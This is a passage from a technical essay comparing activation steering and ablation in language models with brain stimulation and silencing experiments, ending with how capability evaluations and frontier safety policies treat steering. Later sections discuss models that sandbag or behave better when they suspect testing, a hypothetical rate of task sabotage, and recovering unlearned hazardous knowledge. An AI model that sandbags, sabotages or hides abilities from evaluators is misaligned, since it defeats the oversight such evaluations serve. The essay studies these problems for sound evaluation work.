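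A steering vector is permissive if it lets a decoding routine run without supplying any information about the cipher, and instructive if it contains the key.

### Activity around a silenced patch

Silencing one group of neurons can excite others. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021) used light to silence excitatory neurons in a small patch of monkeys' primary visual cortex and recorded activity about 0.3 millimeters away. Of the 214 recordings that changed, 42.5 percent showed less activity at every level of visual contrast, 8.9 percent showed more at every level, and the remaining 48.6 percent showed more at some levels and less at others.

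These changes began about 93 milliseconds after the light came on, compared with 31 milliseconds in the patch itself. This delay suggests they spread through connections between neurons and were not caused by stray light. They disappeared when there was nothing on the screen, so recordings from a resting animal would have missed them. The monkeys became consistently worse at detecting patterns only when overall activity fell in both the patch and the surrounding area. The effects on behavior were mixed when the surrounding activity was mixed.

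Similar effects occur between areas farther apart. Watkins de Jong et al. (2023) report in *Optogenetics reveals paradoxical network stabilizations in hippocampal CA1 and CA3* that silencing CA3 made some neurons fire more in CA1, the next stage of the hippocampus. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* reports that silencing the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, can make cortical activity collapse completely. The paper therefore recommends interpreting behavior in light of measured activity throughout the circuit. Wolff and Ölveczky's review *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* (2018) likewise warns that such experiments are hard to interpret when a function is distributed over a large network.

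### Which lessons apply to stimulation

Silencing an area can stop a behavior even if the area doesn't normally help produce it. In the finch experiments, this happened because the loss of input disturbed another area. Such disturbances are less likely to mislead experimenters who stimulate an area. Disturbing a network can easily ruin a song, but it is unlikely to produce behavior as well organized and responsive to its surroundings as the courtship of stimulated female flies. It could more easily release something simple, like the finches' babbling.

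Stimulating an area can also affect a behavior that the area doesn't normally produce, and it can disturb a skill stored elsewhere. Otchy and colleagues tested this in five other rats by stimulating the motor cortex with light just as each rat began its lever sequence. The light was too weak to cause any visible movement in a resting rat, yet it disrupted the skill. An animal that fails a task during stimulation may therefore still have the ability, and the stimulated area may play no part in it.

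### How later layers respond to a missing part

To ablate a component of a language model, researchers replace its output with zeros, an average or its output on some other text, then run the rest of the model. This is similar to silencing a brain area. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with missing parts.

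In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this effect, called self-repair, for individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. They compared a head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token with the drop in that logit when they replaced the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcorrected and its prediction improved.

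Perhaps 30 percent of the self-repair did not come from any component compensating. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by its size makes everything left in it count for more:

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's contribution

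Here r is the original size divided by the new size. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's contribution falls by 0.5, and r is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 percent change in size offsets more than half the loss.

Steering can have the opposite effect, because adding a large vector usually increases the stream's length. In the toy example from the first section, adding 5v to h = (2, −1, 0.5) increased its length from about 2.3 to 6.8. Dividing by the length then leaves the second number only about a third as large as it would be without steering, although the vector did not change it. A strong steering vector can therefore weaken information the task requires, even if no later layer counteracts the vector.

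Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent compensation often comes from components that were opposing the removed signal all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the signal for the correct answer. They set these neurons to a series of values and measured how much other components contributed to the correct answer at each one. In most cases, the contribution followed a straight line:

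contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the core has its normal value, 0 when its signal about truth is absent, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite statement. The constant "own" is what the component contributes when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 in the normal model, so it works against the correct answer. It contributes 1 when the core's signal is absent and 4 when the signal is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, although someone who compared only the first two values might think it had switched on to replace the core.

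Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 depended on it reliably, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to three values of λ, and the lines also predicted the contributions at two values in between. They had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so other components may be less regular. Rushing and Nanda had thought self-repair was too noisy to follow simple rules. The difference may be partly due to the data, since Rushing and Nanda used general text while Ahmad and colleagues used closely matched pairs of statements. But seven of ten attention heads in GPT-2 also followed the rule when the task was to name Mary or John.

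Moving λ from 1 to −1 is a small steering experiment. It pushes the model toward the wrong answer, and the opposing components counteract that push in proportion, so the measured effect is smaller than the core alone would produce. Beyond −1 their response levels off, so a stronger push might meet relatively little extra opposition, though it would also take the model further from its natural states.

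Some researchers design steering to avoid this opposition. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds vectors at several successive layers so that the residual stream can't drift back toward its unsteered state between them. Self-repair may also help steering work even when it pushes activations too far. *MoRFI* (2026) used steering to recover knowledge in fine-tuned models, and in a Llama model it pushed the activations about two to four times as far as fine-tuning had shifted them. The excess didn't seem to harm recovery, which is consistent with later layers correcting it, but nobody measured the correction directly.

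### Models that return to the question

A model can also correct itself in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward an unrelated topic at every token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, because the steering vector represented body positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, although the steering was still on. A separate judge model scored the first attempt at 0 out of 100 and the second at 75.

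This was rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of its steered answers, and the last attempt was better than the first in about half of those. In the other, smaller models, fewer than 1 percent of answers improved after a restart. The table shows how the result for Llama-3.3-70B changed with the conditions.

| Condition | Answers with a restart | Answers that improved after a restart |
|---|---|---|
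| No steering | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with 26 selected features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The first row is based on 7,892 answers, so this model does not generally restart its answers. The 26 features were selected because their activity differed between answers paired with the right questions and answers paired with the wrong ones. Setting similarly active random features to zero did not reduce the number of improved answers. The selected features therefore seem to contribute to the restarts, but most restarts happened without them.

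Reading off-topic text was enough to make the model restart, even with no steering vector to detect. McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of the off-topic answers into the same model with steering turned off, and it restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases. Steering made restarts rarer and less successful. In the matching steered runs, the model restarted in 2 to 3 percent of cases, and about 50 percent of those restarts succeeded, compared with about 95 percent without steering.

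McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether the model stayed on topic after correcting itself merely because its recent text was on topic. Steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no on-topic text before them, 30.4 after a supplied on-topic passage as long as the model's own corrected text, and 54.5 after the corrected text itself. The researchers conclude that recent text explains only about half of the improvement. The rest might come from resistance inside the network, or the words of the correction might be especially helpful context. Selection could also have contributed, because the self-correction episodes were chosen for having a second attempt that beat the first, whereas the other continuations were not chosen for quality.

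The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures leave out answers that drifted back to the question without one. The true rate of resistance to steering may be higher than 3.8 percent.

### Models that report an injected concept

In some experiments, a steered model correctly reports that something has been added to its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. The vector for a concept was the model's activations when asked about that word, minus the average for other words. An answer counted as a success only if the model said it detected something before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the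 injection from its own text.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. To test whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. It did not say yes more often. Another prompt tested whether the model claimed to detect a concept only because the injection made it more likely to talk about that concept. This prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials.

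Random vectors also led to a report in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were much longer than the concept vectors needed to be. The model may therefore sometimes be detecting a general disturbance rather than a specific concept. Lindsey suspects the model made up the concepts it named in those trials.

Other failures show why the model's reports are a poor guide to whether steering is affecting it. When steered with a vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. At high strengths, it often wrote about the concept without noticing anything unusual. Detection also varies between concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts and found a detection rate of at least 32 percent for 242 of them and a lower rate for the rest.

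The prompt also makes a large difference. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked about them later. The model normally denied the injection, with a detection rate of 0.3 percent. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the rate rose to 39.9 percent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percent. Even when the model denied the injection, its intermediate layers contained clear signs of detection, which the final layers weakened. This is evidence of a latent capacity that a prompt could bring out without further steering.

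### What a failed or partial effect can mean

Suppose engineers add a new vector to the cipher model and the model still decodes only 10 of 200 sentences. The model may lack the ability, later components may have counteracted the vector, or the model may have started decoding and then returned to ordinary conversation. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering with contrastive vectors became less effective as models got larger. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent, perhaps especially in the large models that evaluators worry about most. The engineers can strengthen this evidence by steering at several layers and by scoring the beginning of each answer separately, to check whether the model began decoding before stopping.

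A partial success is ambiguous in a similar way. If steering raises the log odds of an answer by 1, the vector might have raised them by 3 while the rest of the model lowered them by 2, or the vector might have raised them by 1 and later components did not counteract it. Experimenters can distinguish these cases by holding the later components' outputs at their unsteered values, so that only the vector's direct effect reaches the output. Rushing and Nanda used this approach to isolate the effect of dividing by the stream's size.

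For a complicated skill, however, the later layers' response may be what the engineers want to measure. Holding those layers fixed would stop them from counteracting the vector, but it would also stop them from decoding.

HVC took hours or days to adjust to the loss of Nif. A model with fixed weights cannot adjust in this way, so a model that fails will not recover with time. Within a single answer, though, later layers can counteract the steering vector at each token, and the model can react to what it has already written. The effects of steering can also outlast the vector, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed with delayed questions. Switching the vector off halfway through an answer therefore does not restore the unsteered model, and a fair comparison needs a fresh run from the original prompt.

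## Which tests show that a natural mechanism was engaged?

The stimulation experiments that neuroscientists find most convincing replace a natural signal with an artificial one and measure how much natural signal would have the same effect. A good match is evidence that the stimulation engaged a mechanism the animal normally uses, which an evoked behavior alone can't show. Researchers have recently tested edits to language models' activations against a similar standard. One kind of edit met it, but ordinary steering vectors did not.

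### A current worth 7.7 percent of the dots

In the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex, more than 90 percent of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion, and neighboring neurons usually prefer the same direction. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, tested whether monkeys use these neurons to judge motion. The monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots, some of which moved together in one of two opposite directions while the rest jumped at random. A monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights and received a drink if it was right. On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed a 10-microampere current through a site in MT while the dots were visible.

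The current usually made the monkeys report the stimulated neurons' preferred direction more often. The researchers calculated that at one site, the current changed the monkeys' choices as much as having an extra 7.7 percent of the dots move in that direction. At another site, the effect was equivalent to an extra 20.1 percent.

Expressing the effect as a percentage of dots lets us predict a monkey's choices on many different trials. Suppose that, without the current, the monkey chooses each direction half the time when all the dots move at random, and that the current has the same effect as 7.7 percent of the dots moving in the preferred direction. With the current on, the monkey should choose each direction half the time when 7.7 percent of the dots move against the preferred direction, because the current and the motion cancel out. When 5 percent move in the preferred direction, it should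 respond as it normally would to 12.7 percent.

An experiment that tests only whether a monkey notices the current yields no such predictions. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews experiments in which monkeys learned to detect weak currents in every visual area tested, but only after extensive training. The training itself can change the brain. Monkeys that learned to detect a current in the primary visual cortex became worse at detecting real images in the matching part of the visual field, until they practiced with real images again. In the motion experiment, the drink always depended on how the dots moved, so the monkeys had little reason to learn a special response to the current.

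The stimulated neurons preferred different directions at different sites, and the positions of the lights varied too, so a bias toward one eye movement is an unlikely explanation for the shifts in the monkeys' choices. Stimulation had a clear effect at 30 of the 62 sites tested, and at 29 of those it shifted choices toward the neurons' preferred direction. In one case, stimulating two sites only a quarter of a millimeter apart, where the neurons preferred opposite directions, produced opposite shifts. The effect mostly or entirely disappeared when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not represent. The researchers relied on the older picture, in which the current activates a compact ball of neurons, but these controls don't depend on exactly which cells it reached.

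In later experiments that measured decision times, the current sped up choices of the preferred direction and slowed choices of the opposite one, as extra motion in the preferred direction should. According to Cicmil and Krug, raising the current to 80 microamperes eliminated the shift in choices and made the monkeys worse at the task. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* notes that even 10 to 20 microamperes often makes judgments somewhat less accurate.

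Newsome and colleagues also had evidence from lesions and recordings. When they destroyed a small part of MT, monkeys needed a motion signal several times as strong to judge its direction on the affected side. One of the monkeys could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes there as well as before. The lesions left open whether MT was only permissive, meaning that the judgment required it but the motion information came from elsewhere. But recordings showed that MT carries the necessary information. For 76 percent of 60 neurons, the weakest motion that could be reliably distinguished from the neuron's activity was within a factor of two of the weakest motion the monkey could judge. Stimulation also shifted judgments toward whichever direction the stimulated neurons prefer, which would not be expected if MT were only permissive.

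### A current in place of a vibration

In a 1998 study, another group of researchers trained monkeys to compare two vibrations on a fingertip, one after the other, and report whether the second was faster. They then replaced the second vibration entirely with pulses of current in the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the finger. The monkeys still compared the two frequencies reliably, although both changed from trial to trial.

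For example, the monkey should judge 26 pulses per second to be "faster" after a vibration of 20 per second but "slower" after one of 32. The correct answer for the same current therefore depends on the monkey's memory of a real vibration. If the current merely pushed the monkey toward one answer, the monkey would get half of these comparisons wrong. The current must also seem about as fast as a vibration of the same frequency. If it seemed 10 pulses per second faster than it was, the monkey would wrongly judge 26 pulses to be faster than a vibration of 32.

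As far as the researchers could measure, the monkeys responded to the current just as they did to real vibrations. This shows that the current supplied a usable value for the frequency, but it doesn't prove that the current felt like a vibration, since a person can compare the tempo of a flashing light with that of a drum. Irregularly spaced pulses with the same average frequency gave almost identical results, so the comparison did not seem to depend on a regular rhythm.

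In both experiments, the artificial signal had to combine correctly with a real stimulus that the experimenters varied independently. Wurtz notes that, in general, a sharper prediction gives a more precise answer about what a circuit does. Many mechanisms could make a monkey move its eyes when a current comes on, but far fewer could make it treat the current as 7.7 percent more motion or as a vibration of 26 cycles per second.

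### Changing a stored value and watching the next step

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* applies similar reasoning to language models. The experimenters trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a state that changes with each move. The state has a visible part, one of four squares, and a hidden part, 0 or 1. Each move leads to another square and either keeps or flips the hidden number, depending on the move and the current square. Making the same two moves in the opposite order can therefore lead to the same square but a different hidden number. The experimenters used two sets of rules for the flips, taken from two mathematical groups, the quaternion group and the dihedral group of order eight.

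The model wrote down the state after every move. After it wrote the hidden number, the experimenters changed its activations at that token, in layer 12 of 28. They took the difference between the average activations for the two hidden numbers and added only the part that lay in 16 chosen directions. The text did not change, so it might contain "1" while the activations represented 0.

The experimenters knew the rules, so they could work out what the model should write next if it used the edited value. In the table's example, they change a stored 1 to a 0.

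| Next move | Next number without the edit | Next number if the model uses the edited value | Next number if the edit only favors writing "0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the hidden number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips the hidden number | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second row, unlike the first, can show whether the model uses the edited value or the edit has pushed it toward a particular answer, because using the edited value leads the model to write 1.

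The next number followed from the edited value 80 percent of the time under the quaternion rules and 91 percent under the dihedral rules. It did so about 2 percent of the time when the experimenters made the same kind of edit in random directions, or only in directions outside the chosen ones. When they kept the edited state the same and changed the next move, the model's answers matched the actual move more often than the alternative move, by 57 percentage points under the quaternion rules and 68 under the dihedral rules.

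The activations might also have contained the next answer already, because the prompt listed all the moves in advance. To test this, the experimenters copied activations from another run in which the model had reached the desired state but was about to make a move that led to a different hidden number. If those activations already contained an answer, the model should have written the other run's answer. Under the quaternion rules, it wrote the answer that followed from its own next move 80 percent of the time and the other run's answer 20 percent of the time. Under the dihedral rules, the figures were 90 and 10 percent.

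The effect also lasted when the model generated the whole sequence itself. The experimenters kept only the runs without mistakes before the edit, 46 percent under the quaternion rules and 77 percent under the dihedral rules. In those runs, the final answer followed from the edited value 72 and 85 percent of the time, respectively. Under the quaternion rules, though, the very next number followed from the edited value only 66 percent of the time, below the 70 percent success threshold the experimenters had set in advance.

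Blocking attention connections can show how the stored number affects the next one. Under the quaternion rules, blocking one connection at layer 22 removed 94 percent of the effect, and restoring the connection brought the effect back. Under the dihedral rules, no single connection accounted for more than 24 percent of the effect, but blocking four together removed about 69 percent. A stored value can therefore occupy just one or two directions even when it affects the next number through several connections.

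This is strong evidence for the use claim, because later steps read the value and update it according to the task's rules. The results were even clearer in a Mistral model trained the same way, where the next number followed the edit 93 and 94 percent of the time. But the edit did not work in the original models or in versions that had learned only to give the final answer. Training on the intermediate states probably created the stored value that the edit changed, or at least made it usable. The experiment therefore demonstrates how to test for a mechanism but does not reveal a latent capacity.

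### Steering vectors that worked only when they were enormous

The same experimenters also tested Function Vectors, which are steering vectors made from the outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to a task. On the state-tracking task under the quaternion rules, a Function Vector produced the intended next number in 64 percent of new examples, not far below the 80 percent for the edit. But it was about twice as long as the edit and pointed in a different direction, with a cosine of about 0.25. At most 13 percent of its squared length lay in the 16 directions the edit used. Later layers might still have converted it into a change in the stored number, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the vector worked through a different mechanism.

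In a further test with ordinary language tasks, the experimenters asked Qwen2.5-7B to put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt had ten solved examples. In a second version, the experimenters shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "house" might appear with the Spanish word for "river". The examples no longer showed the task, so the Function Vector had to compensate.

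If the vector works by recreating the state that the correct examples produce, then copying the model's activations at the steered layer from a run with the correct examples into a run with the shuffled ones should improve the answers. The vector should also work when the experimenters shrink it to the size of the natural difference between those two runs.

For comparison, they first copied the natural activations at the last token of the prompt, in the steered layer and every later layer. Both models then preferred the right answer to a wrong one on all 64 test prompts. The table shows how much each intervention raised the log probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one, as a percentage of the increase from this copying.

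| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied from the correct prompt | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function Vector at natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Function Vector at full size | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the same length | 61.2 | −10.1 |
| Average natural difference, enlarged to the same length | 61.3 | 8.5 |
| Function Vector for another task, same length | 66.5 | −2.8 |
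| Random vector, same length | 17.5 | −31.6 |

Both predictions failed. At full size, the Function Vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. This is the reverse of the result in MT, where a weak current had a specific effect and a strong current eliminated that effect.

However, the two failures are closely related. If the natural activation does nothing at this layer and token, we should not expect a vector of the same size to do much there either. The model may represent the task at another token or layer, or across several. The shuffled examples were also still in the prompt, so later layers could have attended to the wrong pairs again and undone the change.

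The last four rows add detail to the first section's comparison of directions. In Qwen, even a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, so successful steering there doesn't show that the vector represents the past tense. The random vector had a much smaller effect, so Qwen wasn't equally sensitive to every vector.

### Canceling the vector and reassigning the labels

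Briefly adding a vector might put a model into a new state that then sustains itself. To test this, the experimenters added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. If the layers in between had converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have persisted after the subtraction.

Subtracting the vector early eliminated the effect in all 14 cases tested, seven in each model. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. By those layers, comparison vectors had also begun to affect the answer, so the late effects were not good evidence of a specific representation either. The effect seems to have required the vector to remain in the residual stream through most of the network.

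Downstream compensation complicates this test. Suppose the experimenters add a vector of length 20 and later components cancel 5 units of it. Subtracting the full 20 then leaves a push of 5 in the opposite direction, which could remove an effect that would otherwise have lasted. The experiment shows that the result depends on the added vector for a long time, but it doesn't show how the later layers use it.

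In the relabeling test from the first section, the steering effect did not reverse when the experimenters swapped which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Qwen's vectors moved the log odds by an average of 1.09 toward the same label under both assignments. The part of the effect that depended on the assignment moved them 0.32 away from the correct label. In Llama, the corresponding shifts were 0.23 toward a fixed label and 0.25 away from the correct one.

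Misunderstanding the assignment doesn't explain this. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93 percent of the pairs and Llama on 70 percent, and the push away from the correct label grew when the experimenters kept only the pairs that a model solved both ways. The test rules out a general signal for correctness more firmly than help with the task itself, because a vector might help a model form the past tense without helping it connect the result to an arbitrary label.

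For the comparison with natural activations, the experimenters chose one task and one layer in each model because steering worked well there. They caution that the difference between Qwen and Llama could therefore be due to the task, the layer or the steering strength. They call the vectors unnatural only in the sense that the vectors moved the activations much further than the correct examples did. They did not measure how unusual the resulting states were compared with all the states the models can enter.

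### Five tests for the cipher model

These experiments suggest how the engineers could test the cipher model, whose score rose from 10 to 140 out of 200 with a steering vector. The following tests are roughly in order of difficulty.

1. **Held-out problems.** The engineers test the same vector on new sentences, each with a different key, to rule out a vector that contains the answers or the key.
2. **Norm-matched controls.** They try random vectors of the same length, as Venhoff and colleagues did, and vectors for unrelated tasks, to rule out an effect of size alone.
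3. **Natural scale.** They reduce the vector to the size of a change that the model's own processing produces. Success rules out an effect that depends on an abnormally large push, although even a small push can activate a hidden pathway.
4. **Sensitivity to later input.** They keep the intervention the same and change something the model has yet to process. If the answer changes as the task requires, the intervention isn't just favoring a particular output.
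5. **Agreement with an independent method.** They try to bring out the same ability in another way, such as light fine-tuning on a few examples. Agreement makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one vector.

For the natural-scale test, the engineers need an example of the model decoding without steering. They could compare its activations on the ten sentences it decoded unaided with those on similar sentences it failed to decode. A prompt with several solved ciphers might provide a better comparison if it helps the model decode. If the natural difference in activations has a length of 4, a steering vector of length 5 is reasonable, but one of length 100 is not. The engineers should also copy activations from an unaided success into a failed run. If this has no effect at the chosen layer, they need to try other layers and tokens before they can learn much from a natural-size vector.

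Changing the ciphertext is the simplest way to test sensitivity to later input. If the engineers can find where the model stores the key, they can run a more demanding test by editing it, as in the state-tracking experiment. Suppose the prompt describes a cipher that moves each letter three places forward, so K stands for H and P stands for M. The engineers change the stored key from 3 to 5 without changing the text. The model should now decode K as F and P as K. An edit that only made the letter F more likely would produce the right first letter but the wrong second one.

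Passing this version would be better evidence of a decoding mechanism than a high score on ordinary ciphers, because the model would have to apply the rule to a value that appears nowhere in the prompt. But a test run with steering can't show that the same mechanism works without it. The engineers could turn steering off and repeat the edit on the ten sentences that the model decodes unaided. If those answers also change to match the edited key, the model probably uses at least part of the same mechanism with and without steering.

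The independent method should have different weaknesses from steering. The evidence from MT is persuasive partly because damage, recordings and stimulation all identified the same neurons, though each can mislead in a different way. Fine-tuning does not require an unusually large vector, but it can teach the model something new, so the engineers should use few examples and measure how much information the training supplied, for instance with the excess description length from the second section.

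If the steered and fine-tuned models repeatedly produce the same wrong letters, they are more likely to be using the same mechanism, because there are many ways to get a sentence wrong. Similar scores or shared successes would not be enough to show this. Suppose the fine-tuned model decodes 150 of the 200 sentences. Even if the two models' successes were unrelated, they would share about 105 of them by chance (0.7 × 0.75 × 200). Some sentences are also easier than others, which would increase the overlap.

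### When an intervention fails a test

A model can have an ability even if an intervention fails to engage the natural mechanism for it. Qwen and Llama gave the right answer on every test prompt when the experimenters copied in activations from the correct examples at all the later layers. The models could therefore do both tasks, even though the Function Vectors did not recreate the natural state at the layer where the experimenters added them.

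The same is true in monkeys. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment in which stimulating MT shifted judgments about large differences in depth but not about small ones. The monkeys could make both kinds of judgment, and some MT neurons were sensitive enough to support the finer one, but it presumably relied on other neurons. If the experimenters had tested only the finer judgment and stimulated only MT, they would have learned little about what the monkeys could do.

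When an edit fails, an engineer can sometimes learn more by checking whether the model's activations contain the relevant information. In the Qwen models that had learned to give only the final answer, editing the stored number failed under both sets of rules. Under the quaternion rules, a classifier trained on the activations predicted the next hidden number with at most about 52 percent accuracy at any layer, where guessing would give 50. Under the dihedral rules, it reached 76 percent. The dihedral model therefore had some of the information it needed, but the failed edits alone could not distinguish it from the quaternion model.

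## Should a capability evaluation count what only steering brings out?

A score that a model reaches only with steering should count in full if the people who might misuse the model could steer it themselves. Otherwise, evaluators should treat the score as a warning and check it by other means. Most current rules for testing dangerous abilities can allow for this because they are already based on what an adversary could do with a model, but steering isn't among the methods they list.

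### What the rules ask for

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when testing their most capable models, match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, and minimize under-elicitation and deception by the model. The elicitation methods given as examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools, more computation while the model answers, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps.

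The list is only illustrative, so it doesn't exclude steering. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Whether steering is one of those methods depends on how well it works. In 2025, *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning wherever possible after steering failed in its tests, so a developer could reasonably have left steering out then. Leaving it out is harder to defend now that a better form of steering has matched fine-tuning on many password-locked models.

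OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) asks evaluators to approximate everything that a likely adversary could extract from a model. Evaluators use the highest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on that ability. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. But in September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to classify its Astra model as Critical, the highest level for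 cybersecurity.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". Steering could count as one of the other augmentations, but evaluators don't have to read the phrase that way. Google also notes that other groups may put much more effort into eliciting abilities than its own evaluators do, so evaluations need to be conservative.

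The rules for capability testing at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't mention access to activations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organization that evaluates models, lists all three among seven companies whose policies cover elicitation. For Anthropic, that description fits the 2024 policy better than the current one. In 2024, Anthropic dropped a rule of thumb about using 1 percent of compute for elicitation and instead required evaluators to match the effort expected of adversaries. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to regular reports on its models' risks, including the results of capability evaluations, but mentions elicitation only in its list of past changes.

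### Steering against the suspicion of being tested

Anthropic does plan to use interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, to assess a model's alignment, which includes its tendencies to deceive or sabotage. It wants interpretability to play a meaningful part in these assessments. OpenAI has also given Goodfire, an interpretability company, a role in outside testing. But according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the outside assessors evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

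Alignment tests are hard to interpret if the model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety testing, reports an attempt to reduce this problem by steering. The researchers weakened the model's internal representations of being tested and observed its behavior in scenarios where it could misbehave. They also steered with control vectors to see whether a similar disturbance unrelated to testing would have the same effect.

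Suppose a model sabotages its task in 1 percent of such scenarios, in 9 percent when steering suppresses its suspicion, and in 2 percent with control vectors. The comparison suggests that suspicion of being tested made the model less likely to sabotage its task. This measures propensity, or how often the model chooses sabotage, rather than capability. To measure capability, the researchers would tell the model to attempt sabotage and count how often it succeeded. It might succeed in 70 percent of attempts with or without the steering vector.

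The 9 percent could also be too high. Test scenarios are often contrived, so a vector for "this is a test" may overlap with a more general sense that something is wrong. Suppressing both might make the model less cautious than it would be in real use. Control vectors unrelated to either idea would not reveal this.

The same kind of vector can help measure capability if the model sandbags when it suspects a test. If suppressing the suspicion raises its programming score on new problems from 40 to 65 percent, the first score was too low. Steering would have gotten the model to try, but the answers would still come from the model's own computation.

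### Altering a model to estimate what prompts could do

Evaluators can't try every prompt, so the worst behavior they find by prompting is only a lower bound on how badly the model could behave. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model's weights or activations gives a more cautious estimate. They compare this to designing a building to hold several times its expected load.

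The researchers started with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters that scored 70 percent on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They trained copies of it with eight unlearning methods, which are meant to remove particular knowledge, and saved versions at different stages. Adding one published model gave them 65 models. They tried to recover the knowledge from each with five methods that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or internal activations. Each recovery method had to work for any question, so that a higher score would reflect knowledge in the model rather than answers forced by the intervention.

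The model that combined the most successful unlearning with the least damage to other abilities scored 26 percent, close to guessing. The best prompt-based method raised its score to 28 percent, and the best of the other methods raised it to 66 percent. An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt-based methods. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, then contributed a prompt-based method that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this method in 60 models, but the Institute's prompts recovered more in the other five. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate in most cases, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

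Che and colleagues found that models that improved more when their activations were altered also tended to improve more under the original five prompt-based methods. This supports using steering to identify models that need a more thorough search for prompts. But the cautious estimates came from fine-tuning, and they do not show that altering activations can replace it. When they used four test results to predict a model's worst behavior under prompting, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 if the four included tests that altered the model.

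This experiment cannot measure how often altering a model produces a false alarm. All 65 models came from one that had known the biology, so recovering that knowledge was never a false alarm. The fine-tuning data also came from biology and could have taught the models a little of it. Che and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently from the one they used.

### Who could bring the ability out

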